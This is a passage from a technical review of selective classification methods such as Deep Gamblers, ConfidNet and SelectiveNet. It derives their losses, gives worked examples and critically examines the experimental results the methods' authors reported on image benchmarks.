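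As before, q_k is the true probability that the label is class k. The network maximises the expected value of log(p_k + p_abstain/o), weighted by the q_k. At the best split, moving a little probability from one output in use to another cannot help, so every output in use must have the same marginal gain. For class k, the marginal gain is

q_k / (p_k + p_abstain/o)

and for the abstention output it is the sum of these terms over all the classes, divided by o. Multiply each marginal gain by the probability on its output and add everything up, and the result is the sum of the q_k, which is 1. Since the outputs themselves also sum to one, the common marginal gain must be 1. It follows that every class with a bet on it has

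p_k = q_k − p_abstain/o

Let S be the set of classes bet on, |S| their number and P_S their total true probability. Adding up the bets and the reserve, and setting the total to one, gives

ideal reservation = (1 − P_S) / (1 − |S|/o)

A class is worth betting on, and so belongs in S, only if its probability exceeds the ideal reservation divided by o. Kelly gives a simple procedure for finding S. With equal payoffs, it sorts the classes from most to least likely and computes the formula for no class, the top class, the top two and so on, as long as the number of classes stays below o. The smallest of these values is the ideal reservation. If the label can only be one of a few classes and their number is below o, the ideal reservation is zero.

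When the network bets on a single class, the formula becomes (1 − q_top) × o/(o − 1), where q_top is the probability of the most likely class. This rises as q_top falls, so it ranks images in the same order as the softmax response of a calibrated classifier. The extra output then adds nothing to the ranking and loses some detail, because all images with q_top below 1/o get the same reservation of 1.

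### Three worked cases

The cases below apply the formula to a problem with ten classes and a payoff of 2.2. They do not come from Ziyin and colleagues or from Kelly.

| True class probabilities | Classes bet on | Ideal reservation | Chance that the top class is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, with 0.1 spread over the other nine | 1 | 0.183 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 and 0.3, with 0.2 spread over the other eight | 1 | 0.917 | 0.5 |
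| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the top class has probability 0.9, the reservation is 0.1/(1 − 1/2.2) = 0.183. If the top two classes have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, it is 0.5/(1 − 1/2.2) = 0.917. The class at 0.3 gets no bet because it would need a probability above 0.917/2.2 = 0.417. So far the scores make sense, since the less certain prediction has a much higher reservation.

The coin flip between two classes gets a reservation of zero, which marks it as completely safe, even though a classifier has to name one class and will be wrong half the time. Zero is the right reservation for a gambler, because putting half her money on each horse returns 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 times her stake whichever one wins. The loss lets the network bet on several classes at once, whereas selective risk counts only the single class it names.

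The problem also occurs without an exact tie. If two classes have probability 0.495 each and the other eight share the last 0.01, the ideal reservation is 0.11, still lower than the 0.183 for a prediction with a 90% chance of being right. The nearly tied prediction would therefore be accepted first. The score also changes sharply around such ties. The network should abstain completely when two classes have 0.45 each and not at all when they have 0.50 each, although the chance of a correct answer differs by only five percentage points.

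A perfect ConfidNet has a milder version of the same weakness. It would score a coin flip slightly above a prediction with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, whereas the ideal Deep Gamblers network would reserve 0 for the coin flip and 0.73 for the better prediction.

Higher payoffs make this problem worse. With a payoff of 2.2, the runner-up gets a bet only if it has more than 83% of the probability outside the top class. With a payoff of 6, the threshold falls to 20%. With a payoff of 12, which Jaeger and colleagues selected for the reservation score on CIFAR-100, the probability for an image could be split evenly between ten classes and the ideal reservation would still be zero, even though any answer would be wrong nine times out of ten.

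A payoff below 2 would remove the flaw, because betting on two classes could then never guarantee a profit. The ideal network would bet on one class at most, and its reservation would rank images in the same order as softmax response, down to the point where it abstains completely. Ziyin and colleagues used payoffs below 2 only on the cats-and-dogs task, where the theorem requires them. On problems with more classes, such payoffs would presumably also make the collapse into abstention harder to avoid.

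Trained networks may behave better than the ideal one. Ziyin and colleagues rotated an image of a handwritten 9 by 180 degrees in steps, and the network read it first as a 9, then as a 5 and finally as a 6. The reservation score peaked at the two points where the prediction changed. Two classes should be nearly tied at those points, so the ideal score could be lowest there. The difference may arise because the network never sees the same training image with two different labels, and so has little opportunity to learn to hedge between classes. But this test used only one image, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises on harder data.

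### Choosing the payoff

The method adds only one setting, the payoff, but the results depend heavily on it. Ziyin and colleagues tried payoffs in steps of 0.2, from 2 to 9.8 on CIFAR-10, and used validation images to pick the best model. They found that the network learned to reject better with lower payoffs, though results varied more between settings. As the payoff approached 1, the network no longer fitted its training data well and its overall error rate rose. With high payoffs, the reservation scores became so small that numerical error affected them. This hurt performance at low coverage, where the ranking depends on differences between very small scores.

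Jaeger and colleagues tried payoffs of 2.2, 3, 6 and 10 on every data set, and some higher ones on the more complex sets, where they found that higher payoffs tended to help. The best value depended on which confidence score they read from the trained network:

| Data set | Payoff selected for the reservation score | Payoff selected for softmax response |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.2 | 3 |
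| CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 12 |
| iWildCam (animals photographed by camera traps) | 6 | 15 |
| BREEDS-Entity-13 (photographs in 13 broad classes) | 2.2 | 15 |
| Camelyon-17 (tissue with or without tumour) | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Several of these values lie outside the range in which abstaining is worthwhile under the theorem. Camelyon-17 has two classes, so every payoff that Jaeger and colleagues tried was too high, and the ideal reservation is zero for every image. The betting argument therefore doesn't support the score on that data set. A trained network could still produce small differences that happen to be useful, because training still pushes the abstention output up on images that the network gets badly wrong.

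For softmax response, the selected payoff equals the number of classes on CIFAR-10 and exceeds it on BREEDS-Entity-13. At those values, the abstention output should fade during training, leaving something close to an ordinary classifier. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* also selected a payoff equal to the number of classes for softmax response, using a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups. The selected payoff was 20 for softmax response and 3 for the reservation score.

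A payoff that suits one problem may not suit another, or even suit two scores from the same network. Each candidate value also requires a new training run, because the payoff is part of the loss, so tuning it takes much more compute than moving a threshold. The validation images come from the same source as the training images, so a user can't tell from them which payoff will work best after a shift.

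### The argument from better features

If a formula gives the ideal reservation from the class probabilities, one could compute it for any calibrated classifier and skip the special training. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the learned score is not the core of their method. They attribute the benefit to the loss, which they say leads the network to learn a qualitatively different and better internal representation of the images.

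Ziyin and colleagues' evidence is a pair of t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions. They trained a four-layer network on MNIST with each loss and plotted the outputs of its second-to-last layer. With ordinary training, six of the ten digit clusters were hard to separate, and the network seemed to mix up 4 with 9, 3 with 5 and 2 with 7. With the gambler's loss, there were wide gaps between the clusters, which they associate with better performance.

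The explanation is plausible, since a network trained less on hopeless examples might well learn cleaner features from the rest, but the plots support it only weakly. t-SNE does not preserve distances, so a wide gap in the plot needn't correspond to a wide margin in the network, and MNIST is a very easy data set. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* offers some independent evidence that the gambler's loss does change the features. When networks were trained with this loss, the best-performing group on the most distant kinds of new-class images included two scores that measure how unusual an image's features are, whereas other scores otherwise dominated. That result does not suggest that the loss helps detect the network's mistakes.

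Ziyin and colleagues also report that, for the network trained with the gambler's loss, ranking images by softmax response rejected almost exactly the same images as ranking them by reservation score. This is expected from the formula for the ideal reservation. When a network bets on a single class, that bet and the reserve sum to one, so the softmax response is one minus the reservation score and the two rankings are identical.

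The two rankings differ only when the network bets on more than one class, and softmax response does better in those cases. In the coin-flip case, the largest class output is 0.5, well below the 0.82 for the prediction that is 90% likely to be right, so softmax response orders these two correctly and the reservation score doesn't. On this account, the extra output matters during training and can be ignored afterwards. Ziyin and colleagues' tables of error rates compare Deep Gamblers with the softmax response of an ordinary classifier, so they can't separate the value of the reservation score from the effect of the changed training. Separating the two requires measuring both scores on the same network.

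## Other classifiers trained to discount hard examples

Deep Gamblers is one of several classifiers whose training loss falls when the network outputs higher uncertainty on a difficult image. Three others, dating from 2018 to 2020, also reduce the loss for uncertainty but penalise it differently. For example, suppose a network gives the correct class of a training image a probability of 0.1. The cross-entropy loss is −log(0.1) = 2.30, and the gradient on the raw output for the correct class is −0.9. Under the gambler's loss with a payoff of 2.2, moving 0.6 of the remaining 0.9 probability to the abstention output cuts the loss to 0.99 and weakens the gradient to −0.17.

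The term "loss attenuation" for this trade comes from Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They trained networks to estimate quantities such as the distance to each point in a picture, along with a variance σ² for each estimate:

loss = error² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A larger variance shrinks the first term and raises the second. For an error of 3, raising σ² from 1 to 9 lowers the loss from 4.5 to 1.6. The formula comes from older work on regression with uneven noise. For classification, Kendall and Gal have the network predict how much random noise to add to its raw class scores, then average the resulting probabilities. *UDF-GMA* (2025) still trains a classifier of recorded body movements in much the same way.

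Kendall and Gal also give a reason to doubt that such scores carry over to unfamiliar images. The variance reflects noise in the training data, and they argue that it doesn't rise on such images. When they gave a depth-estimation network pictures from an unrelated dataset, its average predicted variance fell from 0.49 to 0.46, while the variance measured with Monte Carlo dropout rose from 2.8 to 4.9. Their road-scene classifier fits the argument less well, because its noise-based uncertainty more than doubled on indoor scenes, although the dropout measure rose almost ninefold.

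### Paying for hints

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, used a similar loss for exactly the task that Kendall and Gal thought it unsuited to, detecting images of new classes. They add a confidence branch beside the classifier's output layer, which produces a number c between 0 and 1. Their analogy is an exam in which students may ask for hints at a small penalty, so that the number of hints shows how unsure a student was. For the network, a hint is a share of the correct answer, mixed into its prediction before the loss is computed:

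loss = −log(c × p_y + 1 − c) − λ log c

As before, p_y is the probability assigned to the correct class. With c = 1 the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. As c approaches 0, the first term vanishes but the second, a penalty scaled by λ, grows without limit. At test time there are no labels, so the network gets no hints. The predicted class comes from the usual output and c serves as the confidence score, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* notes.

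For the hard image, with λ = 1, full confidence costs 2.30. Lowering c to 0.56 brings the total down to 1.28, of which 0.59 is the price of the hint, and weakens the gradient on the correct class from −0.9 to −0.1. No other value of c does better. In general, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

best c = λ / [(1 + λ)(1 − p_y)], or 1 if this is above 1

A hint therefore lowers the total loss only if p_y is below 1/(1 + λ). In the gambler's loss, abstaining starts to lower the loss when p_y is below 1/o, so 1 + λ corresponds to the payoff o. The two methods also share the problem with coin flips. If λ is 1 and two classes are equally likely, the ideal c is 1, higher than the roughly 0.91 for an image whose top class has a 90% chance of being right.

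A fixed λ doesn't work for long. As the network learns, p_y gets so high on nearly every training image that hints no longer lower the total loss, and DeVries and Taylor found that c often drifted to 1 for all the images. They therefore set a budget β for the average hint penalty, −log c. After each update, they raise λ if the penalty is above β and lower it if the penalty is below. They used β = 0.3 and report that values between 0.1 and 1.0 made little difference to the detection of new classes.

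The budget explains a result from the experiments on artificial two-dimensional data. As the data became noisier, with the budget fixed at 0.3, the lowest confidence in the picture rose. With more noise, taking hints lowers the total loss on more points, so λ has to rise to keep the use of hints within the budget. By the formula above, c never needs to fall below λ/(1 + λ), and this floor rises with λ.

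The network also has to use up the budget when few training images are hard. If a tenth of them are hard, a budget of 0.3 allows a c of 0.05 on each of those and 1 on the rest. But if the network gives the correct class 0.99 on every image, λ must drop below 0.01 before the hints add up to the budget, and the hints go to easy images. DeVries and Taylor found that once the network classified every training image correctly, it began to give low confidence to images that should have been easy, and the quality of the scores fell quickly. To prevent this, they kept some images difficult by cropping, flipping and masking out random patches. So this method needs training errors too, and a shortage can do more harm here than in Deep Gamblers, where the reservation scores only shrink.

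When the penalty for hints is low, the network can also rely on them instead of learning a difficult boundary between classes, because a hint weakens the gradient that would teach it the boundary. DeVries and Taylor therefore give hints on only half of each batch, so that hard images still train the classifier at full strength some of the time. The test error of their six classifiers then stayed within 0.22 percentage points of ordinary training, slightly lower on house numbers and slightly higher on CIFAR-10.

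### A quota of rejections

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) uses a target coverage instead of a penalty for abstaining. The user chooses what fraction of images the network should classify before training, and the network learns which ones to leave out. Geifman and El-Yaniv also use an exam analogy. If an exam has ten questions, each on a different topic, and students may choose five, a student who studies only the five easiest topics may do better than one who studies all ten.

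SelectiveNet has three heads on top of shared layers. The prediction head outputs class probabilities, and the selection head outputs a number g between 0 and 1, with the network answering if g is above 0.5. Their joint loss over a set of images is

selective loss = Σ(g × cross-entropy) / Σg + λ × max(0, target coverage − average g)²

The first term is a smooth version of selective risk. The second penalises the model for answering too rarely, and Geifman and El-Yaniv set its weight, λ, to 32 so that the coverage constraint would hold throughout training.

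Suppose a group contains the hard image, with a cross-entropy of 2.30, and nine easy ones, each with a cross-entropy of 0.10. If the network accepts all ten, the first term is 0.32, and if it rejects the hard one, the term falls to 0.10. At a target coverage of 90%, this rejection incurs no penalty, so the total loss falls by 0.22. At 95%, the penalty is 32 × 0.05² = 0.08, so rejection still lowers the total loss. At 100%, the penalty is 0.32, and rejecting the image outright raises the total loss. Whether the network accepts an image also depends on the other images, so it would accept one with a loss of 2.30 if enough others were worse.

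A fully rejected image has no influence on the prediction head. Without the third, auxiliary head, the network could therefore overfit to a poorly chosen subset of images early in training, before it has learned useful features. The auxiliary head prevents this by learning to classify every image with an ordinary loss, which makes up half of the total loss. It is not used after training. Deep Gamblers needs its initial period of cross-entropy for a related reason, since both methods let the network abstain before it has learned anything.

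At any given coverage, the selective loss is lowest when g is 1 for the images with the smallest cross-entropy and 0 for the others, so an ideal selection head would sort images into two groups without ranking the images within each group. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore trained a separate network for each coverage. Ziyin and colleagues cite this retraining as a drawback of SelectiveNet and present Deep Gamblers, whose loss doesn't include coverage, as more convenient.

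In practice the retraining seems to matter less than the loss suggests. The networks missed their targets anyway. On CIFAR-10, the one trained for 70% coverage answered on 77% of test images, and the one trained for 95% answered on 91%. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by moving the threshold on g, using held-out images that need no labels. They then moved the thresholds further, to coverages for which the networks had not trained:

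| Trained for | Error at 70% coverage | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| 80% | 0.34% | 0.86% | 2.40% |
| 90% | 0.51% | 0.79% | 2.43% |

The network trained for 80% coverage did about as well at the other two coverages as the networks trained for them. The largest relative gap is at 70% coverage, where its error rate was 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the network trained for that coverage, or about 36 errors rather than 22 among 7,000 accepted images. A trained selection head evidently ranks images better than its loss requires, and one network could serve a range of coverages with a small increase in error.

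The drawback may be larger on other data. Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted SelectiveNet's features with t-SNE and found that rejected images of different classes, such as aeroplanes, ships and birds, were mixed together. In an ordinary network, the classes stayed fairly well separated whether or not the images were rejected. They suggest that SelectiveNet devotes its capacity to the images it will answer on. If so, this is sensible as long as the images in use resemble the training set. If the data shift so that many more images look like the rejected ones, the network may be able to do little except abstain.

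### A memory of past predictions

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, started from the problem of wrong training labels. Their method gradually replaces each label with a running average of the network's own predictions for that image. For selective classification they add an abstention output, as Deep Gamblers does, but they give it an explicit target:

loss = −[t × log(p_y) + (1 − t) × log(p_abstain)]

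The weight t starts at 1 for every image. Each time the network sees the image, once per epoch, t moves a hundredth of the way towards the current p_y:

new t = 0.99 × old t + 0.01 × p_y

The value t is a running average of the true class probability, and 1 − t is the target for abstaining. ConfidNet's head learns nearly the same quantity as t, but from a finished classifier instead of by collecting it during training.

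In the first epoch, the hard image has a loss of 2.30, and abstaining does not reduce it. If p_y stays at 0.1 for 100 epochs, t falls to 0.43. The loss is then 1.28 if the abstention output is 0.6, but 3.62 if it is only 0.01, which is higher than the 2.30 under cross-entropy. The gradient on the correct class also weakens, from −0.9 to −0.33.

The slow average makes the method less dependent on errors that remain at the end of training. Suppose the network gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.1 for 50 epochs, then learns the image and gives that class a probability of 1 for the next 100. At the end t is still only 0.87, so the loss still pushes the reservation towards 0.13. The gambler's loss would have been pushing it towards zero ever since the network learned the image. But t measures how slowly the network learned a particular training image, which is a plausible sign of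 the kind of difficulty that causes errors on new images, but not the same thing.

No constant directly sets the penalty for doubt. The nearest equivalent is the 0.99, which determines how long early failures count. At 0.9, they would have almost no effect after 50 epochs. Huang and colleagues call their method insensitive to this setting, but they tested that only with wrong labels and a different loss. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels corrupted, accuracy stayed between 90.2% and 92.6% for values from 0.6 to 0.95, but fell to 84.4% at 0.99, the value they used for selective classification.

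The method also has to store its averages. The journal version, *Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), lists this as a disadvantage and estimates that ImageNet, with 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, requires about 4.5 gigabytes. But the abstention loss uses only the entry for the correct class, so one number per image, or about 5 megabytes in total, would be enough.

### The five designs side by side

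None of the five methods trains its confidence output on labels that mark predictions as right or wrong. All of them start from ordinary class labels, but they turn those labels into a training signal in different ways:

| Method | What supervises the confidence output | Does the classifier change? | Right-or-wrong labels needed for training? | What sets the price of doubt | Retraining for each coverage? |
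|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | The frozen classifier's true class probability | No | No | Nothing; doubt has a target, not a price | No |
| Deep Gamblers | Class labels, through the gambler's loss | Yes | No | Payoff o | No, but each payoff needs a new run |
| DeVries and Taylor | Class labels, through the loss with hints | Yes | No | λ, adjusted to meet the budget β | No |
| SelectiveNet | Class labels, through the loss on accepted images and the coverage penalty | Yes | No | Target coverage, enforced by λ | Yes by design; moving the threshold often suffices |
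| Self-Adaptive Training | A running average of the true class probability | Yes | No | Nothing directly; the averaging rate sets how long past errors count | No |

DeVries and Taylor's method uses joint training, which Corbière and colleagues name as one of its differences from ConfidNet. The other three methods differ from ConfidNet in the same way. Comparing any of these four methods with an ordinary classifier therefore mixes the effect of the changed training with the quality of the score.

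The settings in the fifth column also behave differently when the data change. A payoff sets how unlikely the correct class must be before doubt lowers the training loss, so harder training data produce more doubt. A budget or a target coverage fixes the total amount of doubt, so the network expresses about as much on an easy training set as on a hard one. A g of 0.5 therefore reflects how an image ranks in difficulty against the training images, and is a poor guide to the chance of an error. SelectiveNet's coverage was off by up to seven percentage points even on test images from the same source. On images from elsewhere, a user would at least have to reset the threshold, which helps only if the scores still rank the images correctly.

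## The experiments reported by the methods' own authors

The papers that introduced ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers both report tests of convolutional networks on small images, with training and test images drawn from the same datasets. Corbière and colleagues used MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the network assigns a class to every pixel. Ziyin and colleagues used SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Cats vs. Dogs, whose photographs they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. Neither group tested the other's method. Their results aren't comparable even on SVHN and CIFAR-10, which both groups used, because the ConfidNet paper mainly reports AUPR-Error and the Deep Gamblers paper reports error rates at fixed coverages.

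### ConfidNet against softmax response

The ConfidNet classifiers ranged from a network with one hidden layer to VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, and SegNet, which labels pixels. Because the classifier stays frozen, any difference between ConfidNet and softmax response is a difference in ranking. Each cell below gives the result for softmax response and then for ConfidNet, in per cent:

| Data set and network | AUPR-Error | Failure AUROC | Errors accepted along with 95% of correct predictions |
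|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.70 → 57.37 | 97.13 → 97.83 | 14.87 → 11.79 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 35.05 → 45.89 | 98.63 → 98.82 | 5.56 → 3.33 |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 48.18 → 50.72 | 93.20 → 93.44 | 31.28 → 28.58 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.36 → 49.94 | 91.53 → 92.12 | 47.50 → 44.94 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.99 → 73.68 | 85.67 → 86.28 | 67.86 → 62.96 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 48.53 → 50.51 | 84.42 → 85.02 | 63.87 → 61.52 |

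The last column gives the share of incorrect predictions that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct ones, so lower is better.

ConfidNet did better in all eighteen comparisons, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. The largest gain is on MNIST with one hidden layer, where AUPR-Error rose by almost 20 points and failure AUROC by only 0.7. Judging by the AURC figures in the journal version, that classifier gets only about 2% of the test digits wrong, or some 210 of 10,000. At the threshold used in the last column, softmax response would accept about 31 of these errors and ConfidNet about 25.

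On CIFAR-100, AUPR-Error rose by less than two points. But the classifier gets about a third of the images wrong, so cutting the share of errors accepted from 68% to 63% means about 160 fewer accepted errors per 10,000 images. A reviewer of the paper by Corbière and colleagues saw no significant advantage over the baselines as the tasks grew more complex. The AUPR-Error results support that view better than the last column does.

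The paper also compared ConfidNet with Trust Score and Monte Carlo dropout. Trust Score measures how much closer an image lies to training examples of the predicted class than to those of any other class. It came second for the MNIST network with one hidden layer, with an AUPR-Error of 52.18%, but scored below softmax response on SVHN, both CIFAR sets and CamVid. Monte Carlo dropout was more competitive on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-10 its failure AUROC was 92.08%, practically the same as ConfidNet's 92.12%.

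The way the models were selected favours the learned score. Corbière selected ConfidNet by its validation AUPR-Error, which is also the main measure in the results, whereas softmax response came from a classifier selected for accuracy. This may partly explain why the gains are large in AUPR-Error but small in AUROC.

### Five runs instead of one

The 2019 table has no error bars. In the journal version, Corbière and colleagues repeated the image-classification tests five times and also reported AURC. ConfidNet still had the highest AUPR-Error and failure AUROC on every dataset, and its AUPR-Error lead over softmax response grew slightly on both CIFAR datasets.

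ConfidNet's largest gain, on MNIST with one hidden layer, shrank from almost 20 points to 12.5 because the AUPR-Error of softmax response rose from 37.70% in the 2019 paper to an average of 47.25% over five runs. The standard deviation was only 1.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole change, and some detail of the classifier's training may have differed. In either case, the size of this gain depends heavily on which classifier was tested.

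AURC improved more modestly, falling by 7% on CIFAR-10 (from 0.0127 to 0.0118), 4% on CIFAR-100 and about 1% on SVHN. The SVHN improvement was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

On CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo dropout had the best AURC, at 0.101, against 0.108 for ConfidNet and 0.113 for softmax response. The paper's claim that ConfidNet outperformed the other methods in every setting therefore holds for AUPR-Error and failure AUROC but not for AURC. Averaging many predictions seems to have made the classifier itself more accurate. The AURC and excess AURC figures imply that dropout lowered the error rate from about 33% to 31%. Someone who wanted the fewest undetected mistakes on CIFAR-100 would have chosen dropout, if they could run each image through the network 100 times, as these experiments did.

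Corbière also measured calibration as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 22.4% for softmax response, 15.6% for ConfidNet and 5.2% with temperature scaling. On MNIST and SVHN, where the gap was already at most 0.5%, ConfidNet made it slightly larger.

### Where ConfidNet's gain comes from

The AUPR-Error figures from the journal version and the thesis show how much ConfidNet gains from its head and from fine-tuning the copied encoder, and what happens when it learns from held-out images:

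| Data set and network | Softmax response | Head only | Head and fine-tuned encoder | Trained on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.25 | 58.42 | 59.72 | 38.22 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 36.08 | 44.54 | 45.45 | 31.90 |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 46.20 | 48.49 | 48.64 | 43.15 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.37 | 50.18 | 53.72 | 53.01 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.30 | 71.30 | 73.55 | 73.82 |

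On the digit sets, the head alone produces nearly all the gain. On CIFAR-10 it produces about a third, and on CIFAR-100 none, since its average AUPR-Error equals that of softmax response. The 2019 paper had reported a small gain for the head alone on CIFAR-100, 72.68% against 71.99%. A low-compute head on existing features therefore seems to help mainly on easy images. Harder images require a second encoder, which doubles the computation.

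An ensemble of two ordinary classifiers is the fair comparison for that amount of compute. On CIFAR-10, Corbière measured an AUPR-Error of 54.0% for ConfidNet and 48.8% for the ensemble. The difference in failure AUROC was much smaller, 92.4% against 92.3%.

AUPR-Error is a poor measure for this purpose, because averaging two networks usually reduces the number of errors, and AUPR-Error tends to fall when errors become rarer. The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation, since the pair had a lower AUPR-Error than a single network but a higher failure AUROC. The comparison includes neither accuracy nor AURC, so it is unclear which system would let through fewer mistakes. On CIFAR-10, where the two were nearly tied in ranking, the pair could well have let through fewer.

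Training on held-out images made ConfidNet worse than softmax response on MNIST and SVHN. It lowered ConfidNet's score by less than a point on CIFAR-10, and the small gain on CIFAR-100 is well within the variation between runs.

#### The choice of target

Corbière and colleagues also trained the head to predict whether the classifier was right. On CIFAR-10, AUPR-Error was 45.36% for softmax response, 47.95% for this binary head and 49.94% for the head trained on TCP, so more than half the gain came from training a head at all. The binary head achieved a larger share of the gain on SVHN, where it scored 50.00% against 50.72% for TCP, and a much smaller share on CamVid, where it scored 48.96% against 50.51%.

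One reviewer of Corbière and colleagues' paper called the binary target the obvious baseline and objected that TCP's lead over it was not statistically significant. The objection is strongest for SVHN, where the lead is smaller than the standard deviation of ConfidNet's results over five runs. It is weaker for CIFAR-10, where the lead is more than three times the standard deviation. The journal version repeats other comparisons but reprints the 2019 figures for this one, so it doesn't settle the matter. In the CIFAR-10 test, the loss also differed along with the target, with cross-entropy for the binary head and squared error for the TCP head.

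On CamVid, a binary target did clearly worse than TCP, although in theory it should do relatively well there because every pixel counts as an example and errors are plentiful. The best result, 51.35%, came from normalised TCP, which is closer to a binary label than TCP is. On CIFAR-10, where errors are scarcer, normalised TCP did worse than TCP, at 48.78%. The two CamVid results therefore conflict on whether plentiful errors favour targets closer to a binary label. Neighbouring pixels are also so alike that CamVid has far fewer independent errors than its pixel count suggests.

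Two further results appear only in the authors' response to the reviewers, which NeurIPS published. Giving errors more weight in the loss slightly improved the binary head but did not help the TCP head. In Singh and colleagues' raga classifier, by contrast, batches with extra errors more than tripled a TCP head's AUPR-Error. The response also reports that DeVries and Taylor's hint-based method reached an AUPR-Error of 46.1% on CIFAR-10 and 71.2% on CIFAR-100, close to softmax response on both, though it used its own classifier.

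*Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (Tsiligkaridis, 2020), an early test of a TCP head by another author, found gains in AUPR-Error on three image datasets but none on Fashion-MNIST.

### Deep Gamblers at fixed coverages

Ziyin and colleagues used a version of VGG-16 and compared its error rates with those of softmax response, a Monte Carlo dropout score and SelectiveNet. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the best single network. The figures in brackets express each error rate as a share of the same system's error rate at full coverage:

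| Coverage | Deep Gamblers | Softmax response | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.12% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 3.49% (57%) | 4.55% (67%) | 4.16% (61%) |
| 90% | 2.19% (36%) | 2.89% (43%) | 2.43% (36%) |
| 85% | 1.09% (18%) | 1.78% (26%) | 1.43% (21%) |
| 80% | 0.66% (11%) | 1.05% (15%) | 0.86% (13%) |
| 75% | 0.52% (8.5%) | 0.63% (9.3%) | 0.48% (7.1%) |
| 70% | 0.43% (7.0%) | 0.42% (6.2%) | 0.32% (4.7%) |

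At 80% coverage, Deep Gamblers made 37% fewer errors than softmax response. Part of this improvement comes from a more accurate classifier, but the reservation score also left a smaller share of the classifier's errors undetected. At 70% coverage, the two error rates differed by only 0.01 percentage points, less than one image in 7,000, and softmax response left the smaller share of its classifier's errors undetected.

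Out of 10,000 images, Deep Gamblers misclassifies 612 and softmax response 679. Rejecting the 1,000 least confident predictions removes about 415 errors under Deep Gamblers and 419 under softmax response. Deep Gamblers is then left with 63 fewer errors, almost the same as the difference of 67 before rejection, which reflects accuracy alone. Deep Gamblers does need slightly better ranking to find about as many errors in a smaller pool, but the improvement in ranking is much smaller than the raw error rates suggest.

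SVHN gives a cleaner comparison because the error rates at full coverage are nearly equal, at 3.24% for Deep Gamblers and 3.21% for the other methods. At 90% coverage, the error rate was 0.76% for Deep Gamblers, 0.89% for softmax response and 0.82% for SelectiveNet. At 80% coverage, the rates were 0.51%, 0.61% and 0.53%, respectively. This suggests that Deep Gamblers improved the ranking of predictions by confidence, though by less than the CIFAR-10 results imply. A reviewer of the paper by Ziyin and colleagues called the improvement over SelectiveNet marginal, which seems right for SVHN.

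On Cats vs. Dogs, Deep Gamblers again started with a more accurate classifier than softmax response, with 2.93% error against 3.58%. At 90% coverage, its error rate fell to 0.59%, or 20% of its starting error, while softmax response fell to 1.10%, or 31%. At 80% coverage, Deep Gamblers had 16% of its starting error and softmax response had 19%. SelectiveNet had the lowest error rate at that coverage, 0.35% against 0.46% for Deep Gamblers, a difference of about four errors among at most 4,000 accepted test images.

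#### Borrowed baselines and neighbouring payoffs

Ziyin and colleagues copied the competing methods' results in these tables from the SelectiveNet paper instead of running those methods themselves. They followed that paper's experimental settings as closely as they could and checked the details against its published code. Small differences in software or training can still change a classifier's accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point, which matters when the error rates being compared are below 1%.

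Deep Gamblers attributes the higher accuracy of many of its networks to the gambler's loss, and reports that the advantage remained when the same models were trained with the same software. But its tables give no selective error rates for networks trained this way, so a reader can't separate the effect of the loss from that of a new training run.

The search over payoffs gave Deep Gamblers a further advantage. On CIFAR-10 it covered 40 values, and the reported network is the one that did best on the validation images. The baselines had no equivalent search. Even if the payoff made no difference, the best of 40 networks would tend to be somewhat better than a single one.

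The validation sets were also too small to choose a payoff reliably at low error rates. CIFAR-10 had 2,000 validation images, so a network accepts 1,600 of them at 80% coverage. An error rate of 0.66% means about 11 errors, so one or two images could decide which payoff is chosen. The published results show signs of this. Ziyin and colleagues also chose a separate payoff for each coverage, which should work at least as well as using a single network for all of them. At 95% coverage on CIFAR-10, its error rate was higher, at 3.76% against 3.49%. They acknowledge that on Cats vs. Dogs, at 80% coverage, the network that did best on the validation images was among the worst on the test images.

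"Deep Gamblers" describes the validation images as "separated from the test set by a fixed random seed". If this means that they were taken out of the test set, the method was scored on only some of the images used for the baselines.

Ziyin and colleagues calculated each error bar from the test errors at the chosen payoff and the payoffs on either side, instead of from repeated runs as is usual. The error bar for a payoff of 6.5, for example, is the standard deviation of the test errors at 6.3, 6.5 and 6.7. This mixes random variation with any real effect of the payoff, and three values give a very rough estimate of either. On CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers has an error rate of 0.52% at 75% coverage, with an error bar of 0.03 percentage points. At 70% coverage the error bar is 0.07 points, although the networks are the same. Differences of a tenth of a percentage point between methods are therefore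 hard to interpret.

### Data unlike the training set

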